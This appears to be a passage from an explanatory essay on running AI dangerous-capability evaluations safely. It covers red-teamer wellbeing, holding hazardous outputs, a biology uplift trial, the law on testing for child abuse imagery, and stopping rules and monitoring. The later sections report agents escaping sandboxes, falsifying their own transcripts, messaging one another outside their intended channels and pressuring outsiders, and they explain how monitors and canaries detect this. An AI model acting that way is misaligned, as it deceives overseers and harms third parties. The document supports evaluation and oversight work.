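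These checks matter more in large studies. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect, which takes roughly two-thirds more participants than the customary 80%. If researchers don't check participants' wellbeing until the end, a larger study exposes more people to the same mistake. Recruiting in batches would let researchers find the mistake earlier.

### What the work does to testers

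Testers who know what they have agreed to do may still not know how it will affect them. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff et al., 2025) argues that red-teaming differs from content moderation because testers help create the disturbing material. For instance, a tester checking whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to adopt a white supremacist's language, record the result and try again.

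Some direct evidence comes from interviews by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Pendse and colleagues. Red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness, and those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. If that pattern is common, it is a serious problem for elicitation, because the most useful testers would be most at risk. Paying testers a bonus for each harmful output would make the problem worse.

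Much of the remaining evidence comes from other jobs. In a survey of 188 content moderators, those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. Some actors begin to confuse a character's thoughts with their own. Pendse and colleagues also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. A text-only learner also had an effect, though a weaker one. Abusing a chatbot for a living could therefore plausibly be upsetting. But the experiment measured a short-term reaction, and moderators differ from red-teamers in what they see and do.

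In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study, Ganguli and colleagues asked red-teamers about their wellbeing, and according to Pendse and colleagues, the red-teamers felt positively about their tasks. This is a reason not to assume that everyone suffers. It is weaker evidence about lasting harm, since people can enjoy a task and sleep badly later, and those who hate it may leave before anyone asks how it affected them.

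None of this establishes how common lasting harm is. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming. Evaluators could help measure these effects by asking testers, including those who quit, the same short questions before, during and some months after a project.

### Protecting testers without losing the test

The common protections reduce what testers see or how long they see it. Each can also make the test less informative.

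| Protection | How it works | Cost to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic opt-out | Testers decline subjects they find especially upsetting | The people who know a subject best may be the ones who decline it |
| Rotation | Testers move between disturbing and ordinary work | They get less practice at any one kind of attack |
| Exposure limit | Testers stop after a set time or number of items | A long attempt may end early or pass to someone who lacks the context |
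| Blurred or text-only review | Graders see a hidden image or a description first | They may miss a detail that determines how harmful the output is |
| Automation | Software writes attacks or grades outputs | It may miss attacks that depend on human experience |

Letting testers opt out of a topic weakens an evaluation most when personal experience helps in testing it. Pendse and colleagues report one red-teamer's view that people get more interesting results when they draw on their own experience. A survivor of domestic abuse might notice a manipulative reply that others would miss, but might also have the most reason to avoid the subject. Evaluators can look for another willing tester. If they can't find one, they should record the topic as untested, because readers could otherwise mistake a short list of failures for evidence of safety.

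Rotation and exposure limits are based on the idea that harm depends on the dose. Conflict journalists use the same idea when they compare traumatic images to radiation. If a project involves 600 hours of disturbing material, ten testers would face 60 hours each, and thirty would face 20. If harm appears mainly after heavy exposure, the larger team is much safer. If every hour does the same harm, the larger team only spreads the same total harm among more people. The moderator survey doesn't show which is true, so evaluators should first cut the total hours and then divide the rest among testers.

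Blurring images by default is sensible, as long as graders can reveal one when they need to. Text-only review probably helps too, but the virtual-reality experiment suggests that it won't eliminate the stress. Neither helps the person writing the attacks much, because they have to imagine the harm anyway.

Automation can reduce exposure the most. If software grades 3,000 outputs and people check a random 300, they read 90% less. If they find 15 mistakes, the software's true error rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. Evaluators can then decide whether that is accurate enough or people need to read more. But errors can be concentrated in one subject even when the average rate is low, so evaluators should check rare and severe categories separately.

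Some protections take only time. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind and talk to colleagues about how it felt to play it. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers do the same, and use separate computer profiles for hostile and ordinary work. They also recommend that testers write down their own warning signs, such as drinking more, crying more easily, doubting the value of the work or feeling sick. A tester who notices these signs should be able to stop for the day without having to prove they are ill.

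### Can a contractor refuse?

Many red-teamers are contractors, crowdworkers or volunteers. Contractors may have no health benefits from the company whose model they test, and non-disclosure agreements can make it risky for them to describe their working conditions. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* notes that volunteers and crowdsourced testers have only the protections that organisers choose to provide. OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming, which Pendse and colleagues cite, mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. These are useful, but consenting at the start of a project doesn't guarantee that a tester can refuse a task later.

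A written right to refuse may be worth little if refusing costs the tester money. Suppose a contractor earns £20 an hour for a 40-hour week, and 10 of those hours involve descriptions of child abuse. If she declines them and gets no other work, she loses £200, a quarter of her pay. She may also worry that the company will not hire her again. She can afford to refuse if she has savings, but probably not if she is behind on the rent.

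Evaluators can make it easier for contract testers to refuse a task by paying them for all booked hours and offering them other work. The people who award future contracts shouldn't see which tasks a tester declined. These steps cost money and make scheduling harder, and a few testers might use them to avoid dull work. Those drawbacks seem minor compared with pressuring someone to read material that is making them ill. Employees need similar protection because, even with a permanent contract, they could get a bad performance review for refusing.

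Pendse and colleagues propose an association of testers across companies, similar to an actors' union, that could bargain for debriefing time and health cover. They also suggest that non-disclosure agreements may not cover how the work makes people feel, in which case testers from different companies could compare their experiences. Contractors would be safer if the agreements explicitly allowed this, because few can risk breaching one to find out what it covers.

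If several testers decline the same topic or report similar symptoms, the evaluators should pause that part of the work for everyone and examine how they are running it. Replacing each person who leaves would keep the test going but expose new people to a problem the evaluators already know about.

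## What if the outputs are dangerous or illegal to hold?

Limiting what testers read doesn't stop someone else from copying, stealing or publishing the material. Unlike an agent that escapes from a sandbox, which does its damage during the test, a working recipe for a biological weapon could do damage years later. In biology and chemistry, evaluators can usually avoid this by narrowing the test so that it never produces the most dangerous material. This is harder with sexual abuse imagery of children, because producing even one successful output may be a crime.

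### What a test leaves behind

| What remains | How it could cause harm | Can evaluators get rid of it? |
|---|---|---|
| A working protocol | Someone follows it | Yes, if they know where every copy is |
| A model trained to be harmful | Someone steals it and asks it new questions | Yes, but the training data may be enough to rebuild it |
| A transcript | A reader learns the answer and the prompts that produced it | Yes, but they lose evidence |
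| A trained participant | The person uses the skill or teaches it to others | No |

The danger depends mostly on what the material adds to public knowledge. Steps the model copied from a textbook add very little, but a transcript in which it corrects an expert's mistake may add a lot. Such a transcript is also the result evaluators most want to study. They may need a specialist to judge how much the material adds, which means showing it to one more person.

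The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can access a file and how long they have access. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking it, through carelessness, theft or malice. The chance of at least one leak is about 45% if 12 people have access for five years, but about 3% if three people have access for one year.

Deleting the file ends the risk of holding it, but then no one can check the grading later. A reasonable compromise is to keep the scores and the reasons for them, and set a date for destroying the rest. If a transcript shows whom an agent attacked, evaluators should keep it until the victims have the information they need.

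Evaluators cannot delete a skill from a participant's memory, so before the study they have to choose skills they would be content for any volunteer to keep.

### Narrowing a biological or chemical test

The CSIS guide argues that evaluators cannot perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories in safe tests and, after the recent containment failures, should not try. Evaluators can make a test less realistic in several ways and still learn something from it.

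Evaluators can replace a dangerous organism or chemical with a harmless one that requires similar handling, so that an accident or theft doesn't give anyone a weapon. As with any stand-in task, the result is useful only if the skills carry over to the dangerous material.

They can also split the work into steps and supply the starting material for each, so that nothing a participant makes in one step is used in the next. The test then doesn't show how well people can continue with their own imperfect product. Evaluators who test different people on each step can also misjudge how many could complete them all. If half the volunteers pass each of four steps, the share who could pass all four might be about 6% if success on one step doesn't predict success on the others, or as high as 50% if the same people pass every time.

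When the result is a written plan, each grader can be shown only a fragment. This keeps any one grader from having the whole plan, but it makes errors that arise between steps harder to spot. The average score can also overstate the model's ability. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance. One or two trusted specialists could read a small sample of complete plans in a secure room to check how reliable the fragment scores are.

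When harmful content is a real hazard, evaluators can also stop each attempt as soon as it appears, which keeps them from refining it. Vaccaro and colleagues fairly criticise red-teaming exercises for stopping at this point, because the results don't show whether a user could act on the content. A separate study with a harmless stand-in can address that question.

The study's design may be sensitive, since it can reveal which step the experts consider the main obstacle. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes keep a restricted-access register of planned studies and arrange an independent review of the methods before data collection begins. The plan would not become public, but auditors could still check that the researchers had followed it.

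### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public example of a narrowed biological test is the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

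The study had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task when the researchers counted every participant. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher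 completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and lower values, which would mean that AI made success less likely. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

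The main result does not prove that the models were safe, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial lost most of its statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The combined estimate is more useful because it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely. The top of its interval is well below a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that might raise a safety concern.

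### How the trial limited harm, and when it could stop

None of the organisms was a known danger to healthy people. The researchers had the human cells tested for pathogens and used harmless strains of bacteria and virus. They also designed the tasks to be "chemically and biologically discontinuous". For the virus task, for example, they supplied the DNA instead of having participants use what they had assembled earlier. Participants had to show they could keep cells alive before attempting the virus, but nobody carried out the whole process from start to finish. They also didn't have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

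An ethics review board approved the protocol and every amendment, and the paper also credits a biosafety committee. A separate board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on that board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which have an interest in how dangerous their models appear. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design or its implementation, but it would have been better to keep their representatives off the board that authorised publication.

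The paper describes far fewer provisions for stopping. Participants could withdraw without penalty and keep their pay for the time they had worked, although those who finished received a bonus. The paper gives no condition for halting the whole trial, though the registered protocol may contain one.

The changes the researchers did make were about difficulty. On the second day, after few participants had passed the measuring task, they introduced an easier standard that let more move on. After the study, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original one. These changes were sensible, and neither made the work more dangerous.

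Participants also gained access to new AI models during the trial: GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. This added little physical risk because the organisms were harmless, but participants could still ask an unfiltered model about dangerous ones, and a more capable model may give a more hazardous answer. A stopping rule for this kind of trial could therefore cover conversations with the models as well as the lab work. It might suspend a participant's access after questions about a dangerous pathogen, and pause the trial when a new model becomes available, until someone has checked what hazardous information it will give.

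The paper gives some idea of how this might work. The researchers used monitoring software to record participants' use of AI and the internet, and allowed them to use the models only on study devices during study hours. The records were stored in a research database and Google Drive, but the description of data collection doesn't include a deletion date, and the listed entry requirements don't include a background check. These arrangements seem acceptable for skills that universities teach to undergraduates, but they would be hard to defend in a study closer to a real weapon.

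### What mid-2025 models mean for the result

The trial finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. By October 2026, the models it tested were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models can do, especially when developers add specialised tools. They mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a weakness of the models in the DNA task.

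The participants may not have got the most out of the models either. They had four hours of training, and about 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells, so more prompting alone might not have helped. A future group with more practice could still do better.

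Other work suggests that experts are making rapid progress. CSIS describes an experiment, published in August 2026, in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The experiment required skilled staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence about what novices can do. But it suggests that a result from mid-2025 shouldn't reassure anyone about a well-equipped laboratory in late 2026.

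Repeating an eight-week trial for every new model would be slow, and each repeat would produce more transcripts and train more people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, and running trials with people only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. But the models in Hong's trial had strong benchmark scores and still gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Researchers would need data from several physical trials before they could place much confidence in such predictions, and so far there have been very few such trials.

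### When a biology experiment becomes more dangerous than planned

Life scientists have had to decide what to do with hazardous results several times. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. That December, a US advisory board recommended that the papers leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year. Before the pause ended, the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and journals published both.

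The moratorium prevented further experiments while governments worked out rules for them, but it could not erase knowledge of the existing results, and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. An evaluator who discovers a hazardous protocol is in the same position. Cancelling the next run helps, but finding out who already has the protocol is more urgent. Deciding who may see a hazardous result is much easier before anyone has produced it.

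The United States government began the second pause in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. It later exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals before funding them.

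A funding pause binds scientists who depend on the money more strongly than a voluntary pause does, but it doesn't bind companies that pay for their own research, as most AI developers do. The exemptions are worth copying, because a broad pause can also stop work that makes people safer, such as developing vaccines or, in AI, testing a new safeguard.

Current US policy is unsettled. A broader policy on dual-use research (research that could help or harm people) was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Researchers were to keep reassessing their work as results came in and refer it for review if it became more dangerous. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen harmful new properties, until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to revise or replace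 the existing policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order also called for new rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which CSIS still described as unfinished in 2026. A laboratory planning a study needs to check with its funder which requirements will apply when the study starts.

Even a finished policy would probably leave out many AI evaluations, because these rules mostly concern pathogens and what an experiment does to them. They normally wouldn't cover an uplift study with harmless organisms, or a chatbot transcript that contains dangerous instructions but involves no organism. Evaluators can still adopt the duty to reassess by checking after each batch whether the material has become more hazardous than the plan assumed.

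### When producing the output is a crime

Evaluators have much less room to narrow a test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that UK law forbids creating or possessing it in every context, including when the child is AI-generated. Developers and child-protection groups therefore cannot directly test whether a model will produce it. In a cyber test, evaluators can wait for a success, score it and wipe the machine, but a successful CSAM test would itself be an offence, even if they deleted the image afterwards.

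Without testing, though, a developer may release a model that produces such images on request. The UK government reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase it gives implies 13 the year before. Some images use the likenesses of real children, so they harm those children as well as the people who see them.

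AISI says most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". Several kinds of test are possible without generating the material:

- Check the training data against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This finds only images that someone has already identified.
- Disconnect the image generator and test whether the system refuses a forbidden request. This measures the filter, but not what the model could do if someone removed it.
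- Test separately whether the model can produce lawful adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, but the test cannot establish that it will.

The last method resembles a biological test in which nobody combines the steps. All three methods are likely to under-elicit the model, because the evaluators never see the capability they are worried about. If the indirect evidence is worrying, the safest course is to assume the model has the capability and strengthen its safeguards, without trying to confirm it.

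### Britain's plan for authorised testers

To address this problem, the UK government proposed in November 2025 that ministers could designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the testers would be able to assess models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

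The government left the detailed conditions out of the bill. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a power for a minister to authorise testing through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister's promise of "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", and says the regulations may create criminal offences for breaking the conditions. In January 2026, a committee of the Scottish Parliament agreed to ask the Scottish and UK governments about the power.

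The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection. This did not authorise anyone to start testing. The UK government's May 2026 factsheet for the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still describes the testing defence as a power for the minister to permit testing, and names no authorised testers. An organisation should assume that direct testing remains illegal until regulations that cover it are in force.

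The Act also creates an offence that could cover some forms of elicitation. The offence is to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce CSAM, and the maximum sentence is five years. An August 2026 copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marked the section for England and Wales as prospective, meaning that it was not yet in force. The factsheet says that the offence targets offenders and will not criminalise AI developers. But evaluators sometimes train a model further to find out the most it can do, and with CSAM that could mean building the kind of model the offence covers. According to the factsheet, the testing power can also permit an organisation to possess such a model.

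AISI is helping the Home Office to consult on the conditions. It wants them to prevent leaks, set clear limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. The limits should probably depend on whether the model under test has a safeguard. If 299 attempts to get past the safeguard produce no illegal images, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. The same number of attempts on an unprotected model could create hundreds of illegal images. One confirmed image is enough to show that the unprotected model has the capability, so testers should stop there and use the remaining attempts to test the safeguard.

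A person or a program still has to decide whether an output is illegal. In their protocol for developers and the platforms that host models, AISI and the child-safety organisation Thorn list reliable detection of CSAM as an unsolved problem. Software can do the first sorting, but a trained person will probably need to look at some images. AISI also acknowledges that testing before release has limits, because offenders can modify a model once they can run it on their own computers.

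### The United States, and images nobody meant to make

US federal law has no general exemption for research either. It offers a defence to a possession charge for someone who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets nobody else see them. That may help a tester who comes across an image by accident, but it is useless for a planned test with hundreds of attempts.

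Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, has argued for a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from prosecution. A Senate bill that John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025 is narrower. It would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse material and limit their liability when they do. Cleaner data should make a model less likely to be able to produce such material, but developers still could not check the finished model directly.

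A safe harbour could also give offenders an excuse, since anyone caught with illegal images might claim to have been testing a model. Britain's approach guards against this by requiring authorisation in advance. But independent researchers and small developers may never get it, even though a small developer's model can do as much harm as a large one's.

Evaluators who don't intend to test for CSAM still need a plan for it, because ordinary red-teaming of an image model can produce it. If that happens, they should stop the run immediately and block access to the file. They should not copy it into a bug report or send it to a colleague for a second opinion, since either could be a further offence. Whether to delete the file or preserve it for the police depends on the country, so they need to settle that with a lawyer before the exercise begins.

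## How is the decision to stop made?

Before a test begins, evaluators need written guidance on the relevant law and on who may end the run, because they will have no time to work these out when they find an illegal image or see an agent log in to a stranger's server. In a complete procedure, they also write down the conditions for stopping and watch for them. Software blocks the dangerous action, a person reviews it, and someone with the authority to halt testing decides how much of it to stop.

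Two older fields have worked on parts of this problem. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, plan for one sudden event, while the boards that oversee clinical trials judge harm that builds up over many cases.

### Putting the triggers in writing

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) gives the US standards body's advice on penetration testing, in which a client hires people to attack its systems. The head of the test team and the client's senior management both sign rules of engagement, which list the systems the testers may attack, the systems they must leave alone and the actions they must not take. The rules also include criteria for halting the test, a list of people to call and a process for resuming. If someone else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing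 too.

AI evaluators can copy nearly all of this, but they cannot get the owner's signed permission when an agent chooses its own target during a run. They therefore need stopping triggers that protect people who have not given permission.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary US guidance on control incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that break down or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

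A failed control or a monitor that stops working is a good trigger for halting a test because evaluators can act on it before anyone gets hurt. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether a message board among supposedly isolated agents was serious, and they let the run continue. A written rule to halt whenever agents communicate outside their intended channels would have removed the need for that judgment.

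The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are worth including among the triggers because they can reveal a weak control early. It is harder to decide how serious a near-miss must be to count as a trigger. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations score the severity of incidents, but leave the scores themselves to future work. For now, each evaluator has to invent its own scale, so two organisations may rate the same event very differently.

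A trigger is clear enough if two people reading the same log would agree on whether the test has met it. In a hacking test, "Halt if the agent connects to any address outside the approved list" is clear enough, unlike "Halt if the agent behaves dangerously."

### Monitoring a test that looks like an attack

Irregular points out that hacking tests are full of legitimate attacks, so a monitor needs to know what the particular test permits. The traffic's destination is often the most useful thing to check. The October practices recommend sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of approved addresses where possible.

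A gateway will miss some harm. For example, AISI's agent pressured a maintainer through GitHub, which evaluators might reasonably approve for downloading tools. According to National Law Review, the agencies also want monitors on the model's reasoning and outputs, the software around the model and the machine it runs on. They recommend that evaluators plant "canaries" to reveal an agent that has gone beyond its limits, such as a fake password stored where no agent should be able to reach it. A canary should raise few false alarms, since an agent doing its job would never find it.

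The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that this list leaves out accounts and access tokens. When an agent uses a token, the service that receives it keeps its own log, which the agent normally cannot rewrite. The objection is sound because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Even an accurate monitor's alarms will mostly be false, because real incidents are rare. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other runs would also raise about 141 false alarms, so only 6 of its roughly 147 alarms, or about 4%, would be real.

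At 20 minutes per alarm, one person could check all 147 alarms in about 49 hours, which is manageable. If the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of runs, it would raise about 7,050 false alarms, and one person would need about 2,350 hours to check them, which is more than a year's work.

But the 0.1% in this calculation applies to whole runs, and a live monitor has to judge each action. The run in which Mythos 5 published harmful code had 1,881 actions. If the monitor had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each action, about 85% of harmless runs of that length would set it off at least once. Keeping the rate at 0.1% per run would require no more than one false alarm in about 1.9 million actions. Evaluators can make this easier by applying the most sensitive monitor to a few kinds of action, such as publishing a file, logging in to an unlisted system or sending a message to a person.

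### Block first, then ask a person

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Software should therefore respond first. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, software that enforces the policy, and a way to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. Blocking might mean refusing a single action, containment might mean cutting the agent's connections while keeping its machine intact, and termination means ending the run.

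A monitor that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes but reacts later. In the Mythos 5 run, waiting would have done little harm, because the model took more than 1,300 actions between settling on its plan and publishing the code. But a message that frightens a stranger does its harm in one action. It makes sense to block irreversible actions at the first suspicion and to wait for more evidence before blocking others.

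How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one costs. In an invented example, an hour's needless pause costs £2,000 in idle staff and computers, while each hour's delay in stopping a real attack adds £200,000 of damage. If 4% of alarms are real, letting the run continue for an hour while someone reads the log costs an average of £8,000 in damage, four times the cost of pausing. The evaluators should therefore pause, even though about 24 out of 25 alarms will be false. Waiting is cheaper only when the chance of a real attack is below 1%.

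A person then has to find out what happened. National Law Review says the agencies want people to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them. The different family matters because a related model may make the same mistake.

The review also needs a time limit. If nobody has answered within, say, 15 minutes, the pause should become a stop. Evaluators shouldn't treat silence or an automated reply as permission for the agent to continue, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as approval in AISI's simulation.

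### A named person, including on Saturdays

Scarfone and colleagues recommend naming primary and alternate contacts for the testers and for the client's security group. For an AI test, at least one of those people has to be awake while it runs. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the crash of its package service on 4 July and the first out-of-scope action in AISI's exercise on 25 July all happened on Saturdays. Some runs also last more than a day, so a test that starts during office hours may well cause harm at night.

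The named person should be able to end a run without calling a meeting. Anyone else on the team should be able to pause it and should not be penalized if the alarm proves false. If junior staff have to persuade a manager first, the delay may be as long as the one the automatic block was meant to prevent.

People also need to practise stopping an evaluation. *Key Practices* recommends drills, and *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems. The guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A drill can show, for example, whether anyone knows where every copy of a model is running, since OpenAI found a copy still running ten days into its July shutdown.

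Some reports of harm will come from victims. The October practices recommend a way for affected outsiders to report incidents, and there is strong evidence that one is needed. TechRadar lists a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach in May that Google took about four months to confirm.

A reporting channel only helps people who know whom to contact. In a penetration test, the plan lists the internet addresses of the testers' machines so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. AI evaluators could publish the addresses of their gateways so that a company under attack could look up the source and call them. This would not help if an agent escaped by another route. It would also let websites treat test traffic differently, which might make some tests less realistic. These drawbacks seem small compared with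 weeks of undetected harm.

### Saving the evidence without prolonging the harm

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. The safest order is to cut the connection, freeze the machine, copy its contents, and then shut it down. Evaluators shouldn't keep an agent connected to a victim's server just to see what it does next.

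National Law Review lists what the agencies want organisations to save, as far as the investigation needs it. The list includes the model's weights, any intermediate versions from its training, the test environment, the network logs and actions that the safeguards rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook, but investigators can learn much more about the agent's aim from a hundred blocked attempts to reach one company than from the single attempt that got through.

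Penetration testers keep similar records partly to protect themselves. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording the time, tool, commands and source address of every test, and note that this record can help testers answer claims that they caused damage. An AI evaluator with good logs could likewise show an affected company that a second intrusion came from somebody else. Logs can also contain victims' personal data, so evaluators should restrict who can read them.

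### How far should the stop extend?

Evaluators can stop a single run or all of their testing, and there are useful steps in between.

| What stops | When it fits | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One run | The agent tried something forbidden, but the sandbox held | Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to end any run that violates its scope |
| One task | The prompt or the target is faulty | Irregular disabled the scenario whose fictional company shared a real domain |
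| One environment | Something got out of the sandbox | AISI ended every run of its July exercise and isolated the machines |
| One model | Copies in other tests could do the same | OpenAI shut down all work with the model family behind most of the Hugging Face attack |
| All testing | Nobody knows the cause, or other tests may share it | Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations at the first signs of internet access |

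Scarfone and colleagues write that organisations often suspend only the activities involving the systems in the incident. That works for human testers, because one person's mistake is weak evidence that a colleague will make the same one. It is riskier with AI agents because several copies of one model may respond to the same faulty prompt in the same way, and the July agents also recruited one another. The October practices therefore recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents.

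According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating a single computer may not prevent further unauthorised activity, because an agent can use many tools and connected services. Evaluators also need to cancel the passwords and access tokens the agent has collected. The Australian guidance recommends giving agents short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

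When the cause is unclear, it seems best to pause every run that might be responsible, then resume runs as they are found to be safe. Pausing 50 harmless runs for three hours wastes 150 hours of computing, but leaving one harmful run connected to a stranger's database could do far more damage. If a wide pause lasts for weeks, however, the developer may have to decide about a release without the results.

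### Why medical boards accept weaker proof of harm

A single break-in is enough to justify stopping a run, but some harms can only be detected by counting cases. In a drug trial, for example, a few participants will develop cancer whatever they take, so reviewers have to check whether the treated group has more cases than chance would explain.

In many clinical trials, a data and safety monitoring board considers whether to stop. The board is a group of independent experts who compare the treatment groups while the trial is still running. The doctors and participants usually can't make this comparison because they don't know who is receiving the drug.

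A well-known example is a trial run by the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) describes the trial, which tested hormone pills that doctors hoped would prevent heart disease. Researchers randomly assigned 8,506 women to the hormones and 8,102 to a placebo, and planned to follow them for an average of about 8.5 years.

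The board compared the groups every six months. Frequent checks create a statistical problem, because each one is another chance for a random difference to look real. If researchers check ten times at the ordinary 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. The board therefore used O'Brien–Fleming limits, which demand stronger evidence early in the trial. Roughly, the limit at each check is:

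z = c / √t

Here z is the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors, t is the share of the planned data collected so far, and c is the limit at the end of the trial. With a quarter of the data collected, the limit is twice as high as at the end.

The board's plan allowed a 2.5% chance of mistakenly stopping the trial for benefit and a 5% chance of mistakenly stopping it for breast cancer, the main harm the board was watching for. In a single test, these correspond to z values of 1.96 and 1.645. A z value of 1.8 would therefore have been enough to stop the trial if the pills seemed to cause breast cancer, but not if they seemed to help.

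Looser limits for harm make sense because a false finding of harm does less damage than a false finding of benefit. If a board wrongly concludes that a drug works, doctors may give it to millions of people. If it wrongly concludes that the drug is harmful, the main loss is knowledge, and perhaps a useful treatment. Waiting for strong proof of harm also means that participants keep getting hurt. The women in this trial were mostly healthy, which made waiting hard to justify.

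### The 2002 decision

By late 1999, after five checks, the board had seen small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels. None had crossed a limit, so the trial continued, but the board had the researchers tell participants about the risks in 2000 and again in 2001.

At the tenth check, on 31 May 2002, the z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, well past the limit of −2.32. (Negative values mean that the hormone group was doing worse.) An index combining the main benefits and harms was −1.62, which also pointed to overall harm. The board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up.

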